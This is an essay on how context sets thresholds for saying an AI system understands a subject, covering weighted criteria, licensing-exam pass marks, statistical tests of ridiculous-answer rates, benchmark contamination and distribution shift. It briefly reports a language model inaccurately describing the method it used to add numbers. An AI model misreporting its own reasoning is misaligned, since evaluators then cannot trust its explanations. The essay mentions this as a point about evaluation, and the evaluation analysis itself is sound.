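People routinely judge one another's understanding by standards that vary with the context. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a child who explains that the Earth orbits the Sun because of the Sun's gravity. Her teacher may well say that she understands why. The same explanation wouldn't be enough in an undergraduate astrophysics seminar, and an undergraduate who does well in the seminar might not qualify among experts. A person's understanding doesn't get worse when the standard rises. According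 to the philosophical view called *contextualism*, whether the sentence "she understands it" is true depends partly on the context.

### From degrees to a verdict

Stephen Grimm starts with a minimal understanding, which consists in reliably grasping what depends on what. Baumberger objects that such a minimum either leaves out some of the ways in which understanding can vary or is too strict. Grimm's minimum seems to leave something out, because his higher, "reflective" understanding also requires the ability to put the dependencies into words, which looks like a talent for explanation added to understanding. Grimm could add the missing conditions and let people count as understanding in some contexts without meeting them all, but then he would no longer be starting from a fixed minimum.

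Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, starts from maximal understanding, which is complete and fully connected knowledge, and calls starting from a minimum one of the fundamental errors in the literature. To show why connection matters, he imagines someone who learns four facts from four people, each in a different language: a liquid turned a strip of litmus paper red, only acids do this, the liquid is an acid, and it turned the paper red because it is an acid. She speaks all four languages but understands very little, because she hasn't yet put the facts together.

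Kelp argues that understanding can improve even after someone knows the best explanation, which Kareem Khalifa treats as the maximum. He imagines a student who learns the correct explanation of why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. She then hears a rival explanation, based on Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster, and can't tell which to accept. Later she learns Galileo's thought experiment about a heavy object tied to a light one. If Aristotle were right, the light object would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also fall faster than the heavy one alone because together they weigh more. The student can now dismiss the rival, so she understands falling better than she did at the start, although her explanation is the same.

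For Kelp, how well someone understands a phenomenon depends on how close she is to understanding it maximally. Context sets the threshold by supplying a task, and in that context she understands the phenomenon if she knows enough to be likely to succeed at the task. For a small child, the task might be a few easy multiple-choice questions.

He adds that she only has to be someone who would be likely to succeed if she also had the skills that the task requires. Dyslexic students can therefore count as understanding material that they can't write about in an exam. But the same condition could excuse too much when applied to AI. A defender of GPT-4o might say that it understood the ABAB rhyme scheme and merely lacked the skill to produce a rhyme. Baumberger's criterion of grasp rules out this defense.

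Baumberger doubts that any one maximum fits every context because, as the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argues, people may understand some phenomena that have no explanation. Baumberger finds it more plausible that the maximum is the best understanding a phenomenon allows than that nobody can understand such phenomena maximally. He expects Kelp to answer that the right maximum is complete and well-connected knowledge. Baumberger concedes that this is more promising than Khalifa's version, but he would still prefer an account of degrees that doesn't have to assume a fixed maximum.

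This dispute matters less than it may seem. Hubert and Malfatti, who defend five conditions for ideal understanding, say that anyone who doubts this ideal exists can treat the conditions as sufficient for a particularly deep level of understanding. The more practical difficulty is that nobody can list everything there is to know about blood thinners, so an evaluator can't measure how far a chatbot is from knowing it all.

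The remaining approach is to define degrees of understanding directly and let context set the threshold. Daniel Wilkenfeld does this with two scales: how accurate someone's representation is and how well she can make inferences with it. Baumberger adds a third scale, justification, and a requirement of commitment.

### Floors and trade-offs

Baumberger mentions two rules for deciding whether an agent understands a subject, given how well it meets each criterion. Under one, the agent must reach a separate minimum on every criterion. Under the other, only commitment has its own minimum. Grasp, fit and justification are judged together against a single threshold, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

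Baumberger gives no formula for the joint threshold. The simplest is a weighted average, a device that Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, also uses to compare how well two people understand something:

score = (weight of grasp × grasp) + (weight of fit × fit) + (weight of justification × justification)

The weights add up to 1. In an invented example, evaluators test two AI systems on pharmacology and score them from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Both systems meet the floor for commitment. A school wants a system to tutor students, and a hospital wants one to work out drug doses. The school and the hospital both set the threshold at 0.75 but choose different weights.

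| | Grasp | Fit | Justification | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weights for tutoring* | *0.6* | *0.3* | *0.1* | |
| System A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.82** |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| *Weights for drug dosing* | *0.2* | *0.4* | *0.4* | |
| System A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.80** |

For tutoring, System A scores 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.82 and passes, while B fails. For drug dosing, the results are reversed. The school can therefore say that A understands pharmacology and the hospital can say that it doesn't, even if they agree on everything A can do.

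The weights follow Baumberger's examples. He thinks a closer fit is worth some loss of grasp when scientists want reliable projections of a region's climate, but that a good grasp of a model matters more than a close fit in many educational settings.

Suppose both buyers add a floor of 0.5 for justification. A scores 0.4, so it fails in both contexts. The hospital's decision stays the same, because A had already failed there. But the school loses its only acceptable system, because B still fails there with a joint score of 0.71. The school then has to decide whether it needs the floor. If a tutor that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones is unacceptable however well it explains things, the floor is right and the school should keep looking.

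A joint score can also contain floors that nobody chose. Even with perfect grasp and fit, a system needs at least 0.375 on justification to reach the hospital's bar of 0.75, while under the school's weights it could pass with no justification at all. The school's weights require at least 0.58 on grasp, but under the hospital's weights a system with no grasp could pass if its other scores were perfect. A hospital that noticed this would probably want a floor for grasp too, because a system that can't use what it has learned can't work out a dose.

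Morales Carbonell thinks a joint threshold for the three criteria adds little and ties them together in a way that looks arbitrary. The example suggests that a joint threshold does add something. If the hospital had instead required at least 0.7 on each criterion, both systems would have failed, even though B falls short on only one, and by only 0.1. The objection about arbitrariness is harder to answer, because with the school's weights a gain of 0.1 in grasp makes up for a loss of 0.6 in justification, and somebody has to explain why that is fair.

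### Where the weights come from

Baumberger admits that he has no general method for weighing the criteria. He also doubts that a complete theory of degrees, if one is possible, would work mechanically. Applying the criteria takes judgement because they contain terms that people can interpret differently, there is no sure procedure for determining how well someone meets each one, and it is usually impossible to state exact weights that hold in every context.

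The lack of a sure procedure affects the weights as well as the scores. A weight of 0.4 for justification means nothing until someone has defined what justification scores of 0 and 1 stand for. Changing those definitions changes the priorities that the weights represent, even if the weights stay the same. For example, if evaluators replaced their test of justification with an easier one, on which A scored 0.7 instead of 0.4, A's joint score for dosing would rise from 0.66 to 0.78 and A would pass.

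One of Baumberger's reviewers asked about cases like that of A and B, where each agent is better on some criterion. Without weights, his account doesn't determine which of them understands the subject better, but people often have a clear opinion about such cases. If the account doesn't rank the agents where the ordinary concept does, it may fail Carnap's standard of similarity to that concept.

Baumberger replies that one can find the weights for a context from people's judgements about particular cases. Suppose experienced pharmacists agree that B understands drug dosing better than A. A is ahead by 0.3 on grasp, and B is ahead by 0.1 on fit and 0.4 on justification. Their judgement rules out any weights for which 0.3 times the weight of grasp is larger than 0.1 times the weight of fit plus 0.4 times the weight of justification. More judgements would narrow the range further.

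This looks circular, because the same judgements would first set the weights and then show that the account agrees with people's judgements. Baumberger compares the problem to adjusting a climate model until it matches past temperatures and then citing the match as evidence for the model. Climate scientists can avoid this by splitting their data, using one part to adjust the model and the other to test it. He proposes splitting the judgements in the same way.

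The reply works against the charge of circularity, but one detail needs changing. Baumberger suggests that the test could use judgements about cases that differ on only one criterion, such as his two climate scientists who differ only in grasp. These cases can show that grasp belongs on the list, but not how much it should count, because any positive weight for grasp implies that the scientist with the better grasp has the better understanding. Testing the weights requires mixed cases like A and B.

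Splitting the judgements also doesn't help if they all share a bias. If pharmacists tend to be impressed by fluent explanations, the weights will reflect that bias and the test will seem to confirm them. This is a serious risk with AI systems, because an explanation can convince people without matching the process that produced the answer. Evaluators could reduce the risk by showing the experts a record of what each system did, without its explanations.

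Evaluators can also check how they combine the criteria against Wei's formal system for statements such as "the student understands why the Earth orbits the Sun better than the child does". The system represents standards of explanation as numbered levels, and anyone who meets a higher level also meets the lower ones. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, some higher level represents a typical scientist's understanding, and ideal understanding means meeting every level. Person A has a better understanding than person B of why a fact is true if B at least knows that it is true and A reaches a higher level. Each comparison concerns a single fact, so a student can understand better than her teacher why the Earth orbits the Sun, but less well why tides occur.

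In this system "better" is transitive. If the researcher understands the orbit better than the student, and the student better than the child, then the researcher understands it better than the child. That sounds too obvious to be useful, but it excludes a tempting shortcut. Evaluators who couldn't agree on weights might decide that whichever system wins on more criteria has the better understanding. Take three more invented systems:

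| | Grasp | Fit | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| System Y | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| System Z | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

X beats Y on grasp and fit, Y beats Z on grasp and justification, and Z beats X on fit and justification. Each system would understand the subject better than one of the others and worse than the other, so none would be best. A weighted average can't produce this circle because it gives each system a single number.

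However, Wei's logic doesn't supply the weights. It assumes an order of standards without explaining what makes one more demanding than another. It also covers only understanding why one thing is so, not understanding a whole subject.

### Whether context also changes the criteria

So far, context has changed the threshold and the weights but not the list of criteria. Morales Carbonell argues that it changes the list too, with the task determining which criteria apply. In one context, a person might need only accurate judgements to count as understanding something, while in another her judgements might also need to be coherent. He thinks Baumberger's account can be read as a fixed list with a variable threshold or as a list from which each context selects.

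One reason he gives against a fixed list is that it would have to include everything that could matter for any task, and nobody can know that in advance, because people keep finding new ways to pursue their goals. Another is that an evaluator with a fixed list has to consider every criterion each time, including irrelevant ones. He also hopes to make some old disputes less pressing. For example, philosophers who disagree about whether understanding requires truth may have different tasks in mind, and truth could be necessary for one task but not the other.

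A defender of the fixed list can reply that an irrelevant criterion gets a weight of zero. Morales Carbonell answers that a list whose weights can be set to zero by context is equivalent to his own view. He may be right logically, but in an evaluation, giving a criterion zero weight differs from omitting it, because someone has to write down the zero and defend it. A reader may not notice that a company's report leaves out justification, but she will ask why if the report gives it a weight of zero.

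Some contexts that seem to change the criteria actually change what the system has to understand. For example, a good pharmacology tutor has to notice what a student has misunderstood, and Baumberger's list of criteria doesn't include this ability. But it is an understanding of the student rather than of pharmacology, and an evaluator can assess it separately.

Morales Carbonell's view is more convincing when the purpose of the whole system changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who use AI as a tool may care mostly about its performance, while people who study a chess program to learn its strategies may care more about its internal model. If the system serves as a companion or therapist, its history with a person and even its subjective experience could matter. None of Baumberger's criteria measures subjective experience, so changing their weights cannot account for it. Someone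 who thinks a therapist has to know what grief feels like needs a different list of criteria. For renewing prescriptions or calculating doses, the four criteria are probably enough.

### Whose context counts

A company, a patient and a regulator who ask whether a chatbot understands blood thinners may have different standards in mind. In *The Epistemology of Understanding*, Bachmann objects that neither Kelp nor Baumberger makes clear whose context sets the threshold. He distinguishes the person who has the problem, the person who is supposed to solve it, and the person who says whether the solver understands, and he holds that the last of these sets the threshold. On his account, a speaker who says that someone understands a subject is right if that person knows some facts about it and how they depend on one another, and can use this knowledge to solve every problem the speaker considers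 relevant.

In Bachmann's main example, a father, Martin, is on a beach with his daughter, who asks whether he understands the tides. He says he does, and explains how the Moon's gravity makes the water bulge on both sides of the Earth. That evening he tells the story to a physicist friend, who points out that he left out the Sun, and that the tides also move the land and slightly slow the Earth's rotation. Martin knew none of this, and concludes that he doesn't understand the tides. Bachmann thinks Martin was right both times. He could answer any question his daughter was likely to ask, but very few of the questions the physicist might ask.

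Bachmann argues that Martin learned from the physicist that his understanding was limited, not false, and that he could still answer his daughter's questions the next day. A sceptic could object that Martin was exaggerating on the beach and that the physicist corrected him. Even if the sceptic is right about the word "understand", Martin's two statements are compatible once he says which problems he means.

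Bachmann's account has an awkward result, though, when applied to a prescription chatbot. The company's managers, thinking only of routine renewals, may be right to say that the chatbot understands the drugs, and a doctor thinking of patients with new ulcers may be equally right to say that it doesn't. Bachmann includes some protection against easy verdicts. Solutions have to be correct, and someone who only recites another person's answer doesn't understand the problem, even if whoever is judging her is in too much of a hurry to care. But his account doesn't protect against someone who judges understanding by considering too few problems.

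Morales Carbonell allows assessors to use different standards without either being mistaken, as in art, where incompatible interpretations of a work can both be good. But in science, he thinks people engaged in the same task should use the same standard, and if they reach different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake. Drug safety is surely closer to science than to art in this respect.

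Kelp's idea that a *task* sets the threshold offers a solution. The task of renewing prescriptions for blood thinners without a doctor's review includes handling patients who have developed ulcers, whether or not the company thinks of them. If the regulator describes the task before granting permission, the speaker's state of mind no longer matters. A company can still hold its product to a higher standard, and a patient can still insist on seeing a doctor, but neither can lower the threshold for everyone else.

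The head of Utah's AI office and the licensing board members who wanted Doctronic halted might agree on every detail of the task and still disagree about how well a system has to do it. They could then argue about that threshold directly, which is more productive than arguing about whether the chatbot really understands. Chen and colleagues see a precedent in the debate over AI fairness, where people reached opposite conclusions because they defined fairness in conflicting ways.

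### How professional examinations set a pass mark

Licensing boards have long had to turn degrees of competence into pass-or-fail decisions. Many use the Angoff method, in which a panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to practice. Each panelist estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the panel's average estimates for all the questions.

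Suppose a panel estimates that a barely competent pharmacist would have chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35 of answering five questions correctly. These add up to 3.5, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. The panel can set this pass mark before anyone takes the exam, and it depends on what the job requires, not on how well the other candidates do. Evaluators of AI could set pass marks in the same way.

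Evaluators should be careful about applying the pass mark from a human pharmacy exam to an AI system. Pharmacists have a good idea of what a barely competent pharmacist is like, and they can expect her to make most of her mistakes on the hard questions. Nobody has enough experience with barely competent AI systems to say which questions they would miss. On a five-question test with a pass mark of 80%, a model could pass by answering the four harder questions correctly, even if it missed the easiest one, which might be whether to renew a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer. One remedy is to require correct answers to certain questions, whatever the system's total score.

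A human pass mark can also be too easy for a machine to reach. Chen and colleagues cite a result that put GPT-4, a 2023 model with no experience of legal practice, in the top 10% on the bar exam. A mark that separates prepared law graduates from unprepared ones may therefore be of little use for judging which AI systems understand the law.

Professional exams combine separate abilities in much the way that Baumberger describes. The score on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use, is a weighted average of multiple-choice questions (50%), essays (30%) and practical tasks (20%), so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. But most states also require a separate exam on professional ethics, which candidates must pass however skilled they are in contract law. The main licensing exam for American doctors has three steps, and candidates must pass each one.

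The exams also show that expert procedures leave room for disagreement. A score of 265 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination has been enough to pass in Minnesota but not in Texas. New lawyers do much the same work in both states, so the different pass marks probably reflect the two authorities' judgement more than any difference in the work. A procedure can make an AI regulator's reasons for a threshold public and make the threshold harder to change quietly, but the regulator shouldn't expect it to find the one correct threshold.

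### What stops the threshold from moving

If context sets the threshold, someone who dislikes a verdict can always claim that the context was different. Suppose the company that makes System A wants to sell it for drug dosing, where it scored 0.66. The company argues that accuracy matters most in a hospital, and moves 0.25 of the weight from justification to fit. The weights are now 0.2, 0.65 and 0.15, and A's score is 0.18 + 0.52 + 0.06 = 0.76. The unchanged system now passes, and the argument for the new weights sounds reasonable.

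As with the weights in Weisberg's measure of fit, the regulator should fix the weights, the floors and the bar before seeing any results, and the people who choose them should have no stake in the outcome. Evaluators should also publish the separate scores, so that a hospital with other priorities can apply its own weights. And they can report how far the weights would have to move to change the verdict. If fit and justification share equally whatever weight grasp doesn't get, System B passes as long as grasp gets 0.4 or less, and System A passes only if grasp gets at least 0.5. A hospital that is sure grasp should count for less than 0.4 doesn't have to settle on an exact figure. (Scores also vary with the sample of test cases, which is a separate source of doubt.)

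Sometimes there are good reasons to change a threshold. In 2020, the California Supreme Court lowered the pass mark for the state's bar exam from 1,440 to 1,390 points out of 2,000. A score of 1,400 became a passing score, though it showed no more understanding of law than before. Because the court made the change openly, people could take the lower pass mark into account when comparing pass rates. A regulator who changes the threshold for AI systems could help people make fair comparisons by announcing the change and applying the new threshold to old results as well.

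Thresholds can also move upward. Someone convinced that machines can't understand anything may demand a harder test each time a system passes one. New tests are often necessary, because a test becomes worse evidence once developers start training their systems to pass it. Chen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. But replacing overly familiar questions is different from raising the threshold. One way to tell the difference is to give the new test to people who already do the job well. If experienced pharmacists fail it, the threshold is higher than the one people apply to pharmacists.

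A regulator may still want a higher standard for a machine, for example because one faulty system could repeat the same mistake with thousands of patients. The regulator should then justify that standard by the harm that errors could cause, without claiming that the pharmacists don't understand their drugs.

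## Testing statistically whether a threshold has been met

A regulator testing whether a system meets a threshold can ask only a small share of the questions users might ask, so a system that does well on her sample may have been lucky. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) shows how many questions she needs and what she can conclude from the answers.

Their test, like Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, is based only on how an agent answers questions. They defend this with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's maxim that a concept has no meaning beyond its practical consequences. Someone who rejects the maxim can still use the test as evidence, because the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

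### A domain as a set of questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a domain by four things:

- **A set of questions, Q.** A word like "arithmetic" is too vague, because people expect more of a professional mathematician than of a tenth-grader. An evaluator could instead describe a process that generates the questions, such as drawing two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four basic operations. If a question is in the set, its natural rephrasings should be too.
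- **A probability distribution over Q, written Δ.** This sets how likely each question is to come up. It can reflect how common, important or difficult the questions are.
- **A set of answers, A,** which includes "I don't know".
- **A scoring function, S,** which gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is *ridiculous*.

The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It might be 0 for 1 + 1, but close to 1 for whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. For Utah's prescription chatbot, the equivalent of "I don't know" is referring a case to a doctor. If every referral scored 0.7 and the pass mark were also 0.7, a chatbot that referred every case would pass without renewing any prescriptions.

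An agent understands the domain if its average score over the whole domain is at least the **passing grade** (PG), for example 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is no more than a very low limit (RID), for example 0.001. The right values depend on the context, as with the pass marks of professional exams.

The second condition matters because an average can be high even when one answer is terrible. A pharmacist who answered 99 questions perfectly and recommended bleach for the hundredth would average 0.99, but few people would say she understood medicines. Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't require the rate of ridiculous answers to be zero, because no finite test could establish that and people who understand a subject also have occasional lapses. One way to choose the limit is to decide how many questions a user should be able to ask without seeing a ridiculous answer. For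 a 95% chance of seeing none in 100 questions, (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ has to be 0.95, which makes RID about 0.0005.

In medicine, the worst answers may not look ridiculous. Double the correct dose can seem sensible to a patient. An evaluator of a medical system could use the same mathematics but give a score of 0 to dangerous answers instead of ridiculous ones.

### Three possible verdicts

The evaluator draws n questions independently from Δ and chooses δ, the largest chance of a wrong verdict that she will accept, such as 5%. She calculates the average score, ŝ, and the share of ridiculous answers, r̂. For each of these, she then works out the lowest and highest true values that are still plausible, L and U, and gives one of three verdicts:

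| Verdict | When |
|---|---|
| The agent understands | L(ŝ) ≥ PG **and** U(r̂) ≤ RID |
| The agent does not understand | U(ŝ) < PG **or** L(r̂) > RID |
| No conclusion | Neither of these holds, so she needs more questions |

To decide which values are plausible, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a standard measure of the distance between an observed average x and a possible true average y:

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

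The distance is zero when x and y are equal and grows as they move apart. If the true average is y, the chance of getting a result from n questions that is at least as far from y as x is, in the same direction, is at most e^(−n·d(x, y)). So y remains plausible as long as n·d(x, y) is at most ln(1/δ), which is about 3 when δ is 5%. L is the smallest plausible y and U is the largest.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on 100 questions. For y = 0.811, the distance is 0.030, and 100 × 0.030 = 3. The test therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the true average is at least about 0.81. (This bound is cautious because it also has to cover partial credit. If every answer is simply right or wrong, an exact calculation gives about 0.84.)

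| Questions | True average after a score of 0.9 | Highest plausible ridiculous-answer rate, none seen | Highest plausible rate, three seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 to 0.999 | 26% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.811 to 0.962 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 to 0.924 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 to 0.908 | 0.030% | 0.094% |

With 100 questions, a score of 0.9 is enough to meet a passing grade of 0.7. The same score is inconclusive for a passing grade of 0.85, because 0.85 falls within the range of uncertainty around the score, 0.811 to 0.962.

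The verdict "does not understand" uses δ/2 instead of δ, so the upper averages in the table have 97.5% confidence. This is because an agent that meets both conditions could fail by bad luck on either one, and the two chances add up. The verdict "understands" needs no correction, because an agent that falls short on a condition can pass only by being lucky on that condition, and the chance of that is at most δ.

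The 95% means that a system that falls short of the threshold will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a system that passed meets the threshold. If a regulator tested 100 systems that all fell short, she could still expect as many as five to pass, all of them wrongly.

### How many questions it takes to rule out absurd answers

When a system gives no ridiculous answers, the bound is easy to derive. If the true rate is r, the chance of getting through n independent questions without a ridiculous answer is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

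(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs 3/n to be 0.001, which takes about 3,000 questions (exactly 2,995) with no ridiculous answers. A limit of 0.05% takes about twice as many. Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's bound, one ridiculous answer raises the number needed for 0.1% from 3,000 to about 5,700, and three raise it to about 9,400.

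A test can easily fail to show that a good system meets the limit. If the system's true rate of ridiculous answers is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 questions without one. To have a 95% chance, it would need a rate of about one in 58,000. The test will therefore usually be inconclusive for a system that is only moderately better than the limit, and the developer will have to pay for a longer one.

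Leyton-Brown and Shoham put the cost of human grading at $5 to $50 an answer. At $10 each, grading 10,000 answers would cost $100,000, and the developer would have to repeat the test after retraining the system. Automatic grading is cheaper, but a limit this low leaves little room for grading errors. If a grading program wrongly marked one good answer in 1,000 as ridiculous, it would wrongly mark about three of a flawless system's 3,000 answers. People could check those three at little cost, but they would have to read far more answers to find the ridiculous ones that the program had missed.

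### How explanations reduce the number

A teacher who asks a student to show her work learns how the student would answer many similar questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham make this precise. Suppose an agent says that it answers every multiplication question by a certain procedure, α. The evaluator checks the procedure itself and finds that it scores s_α on all the questions it covers. If those questions make up a share p of the domain, the agent's true average is:

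s = p·s_α + (1 − p)·s̄

Here s̄ is the average on the remaining questions, and the evaluator has to sample only those. The same reasoning applies to ridiculous answers. If the procedure covers half the domain and never gives one, the rate on the other half can be as high as 0.2% without pushing the overall rate above 0.1%, so 1,500 questions are enough instead of 3,000. If the procedure covers 90% of the domain, 300 are enough.

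This assumes that the agent used the procedure it described and that it would use it reliably on every question the procedure covers. The first assumption is often false for language models, as when Claude said it had carried the 1 when it had added by another method. The second is false whenever a model has a sound mechanism that other mechanisms sometimes override.

The explanation also has to be an exact procedure, such as a program, an equation or a lookup table. In November 2023, Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They then asked whether B or C started first. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, so "I don't know" would have been an excellent answer. ChatGPT put B first, reasoning that C must have started after B because it ended before B. An evaluator can't infer anything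 about other questions from an explanation like that, though it may be a reason to ask more of them.

A developer can make both assumptions true by turning the procedure into ordinary software. Suppose the company behind a prescription chatbot routes every renewal through a program that sends any patient with a recorded bleeding ulcer to a doctor. An engineer can read the program and confirm this. The evaluator can then use her questions to test what the program doesn't cover, such as whether the chatbot records a possible ulcer when a patient mentions only stomach pain and black stools.

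### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models did not understand any nontrivial domain. Models did well on very narrow sets of questions, such as the capitals of countries, but were unreliable on anything broader and sometimes gave ridiculous answers. That was a reasonable judgement of the models available then.

The strongest models now easily meet a passing grade of 0.7 in some very demanding subjects. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 new problems in theoretical physics, which implies a true average of at least 0.89 if one treats the problems as a random sample of such calculations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Models have also improved on questions written to trip them up. The human average on SimpleBench, a set of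 more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, is 83.7%, based on only nine people. The SimpleBench team has crossed out the sentence on its website that said people outperformed every model.

The second condition is harder to assess. Even if Astra's one wrong answer in physics was not ridiculous, 50 expert problems without a ridiculous answer can only rule out rates above about 6%. That is far too few to show a rate below 0.1%, however hard the problems are. The set may also omit the questions most likely to draw ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham warn that test writers leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask. They doubt that this is a serious problem, because a system without common sense would presumably fail the sophisticated questions too, but the models of 2026 make that less certain.

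### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the kind of question that experts leave out. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote a starting question for each of 136 families and added three close variants, for a total of 544 questions. They kept a starting question only if it was easy to explain, people could solve it without special knowledge, and a wrong answer would look absurd. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

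On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When one success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100%. Kelly and colleagues also counted a family as passed only if a model answered all four variants correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers. By this measure, the same five models averaged about 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families; Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

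An average doesn't show how a system's errors are distributed. Two models could each get 97% of answers right in different ways. The first is always right on 97% of the families and always wrong on the rest, while the second has a 3% chance of error on every question. The first would pass 97% of the families, but the second would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. A user could learn which questions not to ask the first model, but could never fully rely on any answer from the second. The five best models fall between these extremes, so their errors are partly concentrated in certain families and partly random.

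Chance errors add up over a task with many steps. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with a high single-try score could still fail most long tasks. If each step has a 97% chance of success and one error ruins the result, the model will fail a 23-step task slightly more often than it succeeds.

Other studies have found the same instability with different kinds of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that rewording a question often changed the answer, even when the researchers had switched off random variation in the models' output. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated data science tasks about 100 times each and found failures that a single run would have missed.

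On Humanity's First Exam, Astra got 2.2% of its single answers wrong. If even one in twenty of those was ridiculous, its rate of ridiculous answers would be 0.11%, just over a limit of 0.1%. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would look absurd, so Astra, the best model of November 2026, would probably still fail Leyton-Brown and Shoham's second condition on this set.

That is weak evidence of how often the model would give ridiculous answers elsewhere. The researchers chose questions that models had trouble with, and mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts mugs in an image may be entirely reliable on a written question about contract law. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, and a fair comparison of consistency would require people to answer each family 16 times too.

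A model that misreads one neon sign is likely to misread the next, so the four variants in a family are not independent. Treating them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. Rojas reports that the researchers therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole families rather than single questions.

### Questions the system has seen before

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's guarantee holds only if the evaluator draws her questions independently of what the system has learned. If some of the questions were in its training data, the sample contains a higher proportion of familiar questions than the domain does, and the system will look better than it is. Researchers call this **contamination**.

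Suppose a model has memorized the answers to half the questions in a public test and gets 70% of new ones right. It will score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Asking more questions from the same test doesn't correct this error. With 10,000 of them, the evaluator would have 95% confidence that the model's true accuracy was at least 0.84, although its accuracy on new questions is 0.7.

OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI also tried new benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports a score of 39% on a version that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memorization may not explain the whole difference, because the newer vulnerabilities could be harder to exploit. One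 way to find out would be to give both versions to skilled people who hadn't seen either set of vulnerabilities.

Evaluators usually keep questions secret so that systems can't learn them in training, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of their 544 questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) also recommends putting a distinctive string of characters in a test's files, so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. Neither method stops a system from learning very similar questions from other sources. That isn't a problem if users will ask similar questions too, but an evaluator who wants evidence of understanding still has to include cases that the system couldn't have seen.

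### Tests unlike actual use

The guarantee also applies only to the distribution Δ from which the evaluator drew her questions. If users ask a different mix of questions (**distribution shift**), the true average and the rate of ridiculous answers may both differ.

Suppose a prescription chatbot gives a dangerous answer for one in 10,000 patients whose health hasn't changed, and for one in 50 of those whose health has. If patients with a change make up 1% of the test cases, the overall rate is 0.03%, well under a limit of 0.1%. But if they make up 10% of the real patients, the rate is 0.21%, which exceeds the limit. A test based on routine renewals could easily pass a chatbot that is over the limit with real patients.

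Asking more questions from the wrong mix is an inefficient way to correct it. A test of 3,000 cases would include only about 30 patients with a change, and 30 cases without a dangerous answer can only rule out rates above about 10%. The evaluator would do better to sample patients with and without a change separately, including enough with a change to test whether their rate of dangerous answers is below the limit. She can then recalculate the overall rate for whatever mix a clinic expects.

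Many benchmarks don't sample from any defined domain. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that more than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to get, while 17% used random sampling. They give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

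Some benchmarks have a deliberately skewed mix of questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, excluded any that the leading models of the time could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. This is a good way to make a test that will last, but a low score on it doesn't mean that a model usually fails expert questions, because the high failure rate was partly a result of how the questions were chosen.

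### Training for the test

Even a secret test with the right mix of questions becomes less informative when developers use it repeatedly, partly because a system can pass by luck. If a company submits 20 versions that all fall short, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The evaluator can keep this chance below 5% by dividing the 5% among the 20 attempts, so that each version has a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. Showing that a version gives ridiculous answers less than 0.1% of the time then takes about 6,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, instead of 3,000.

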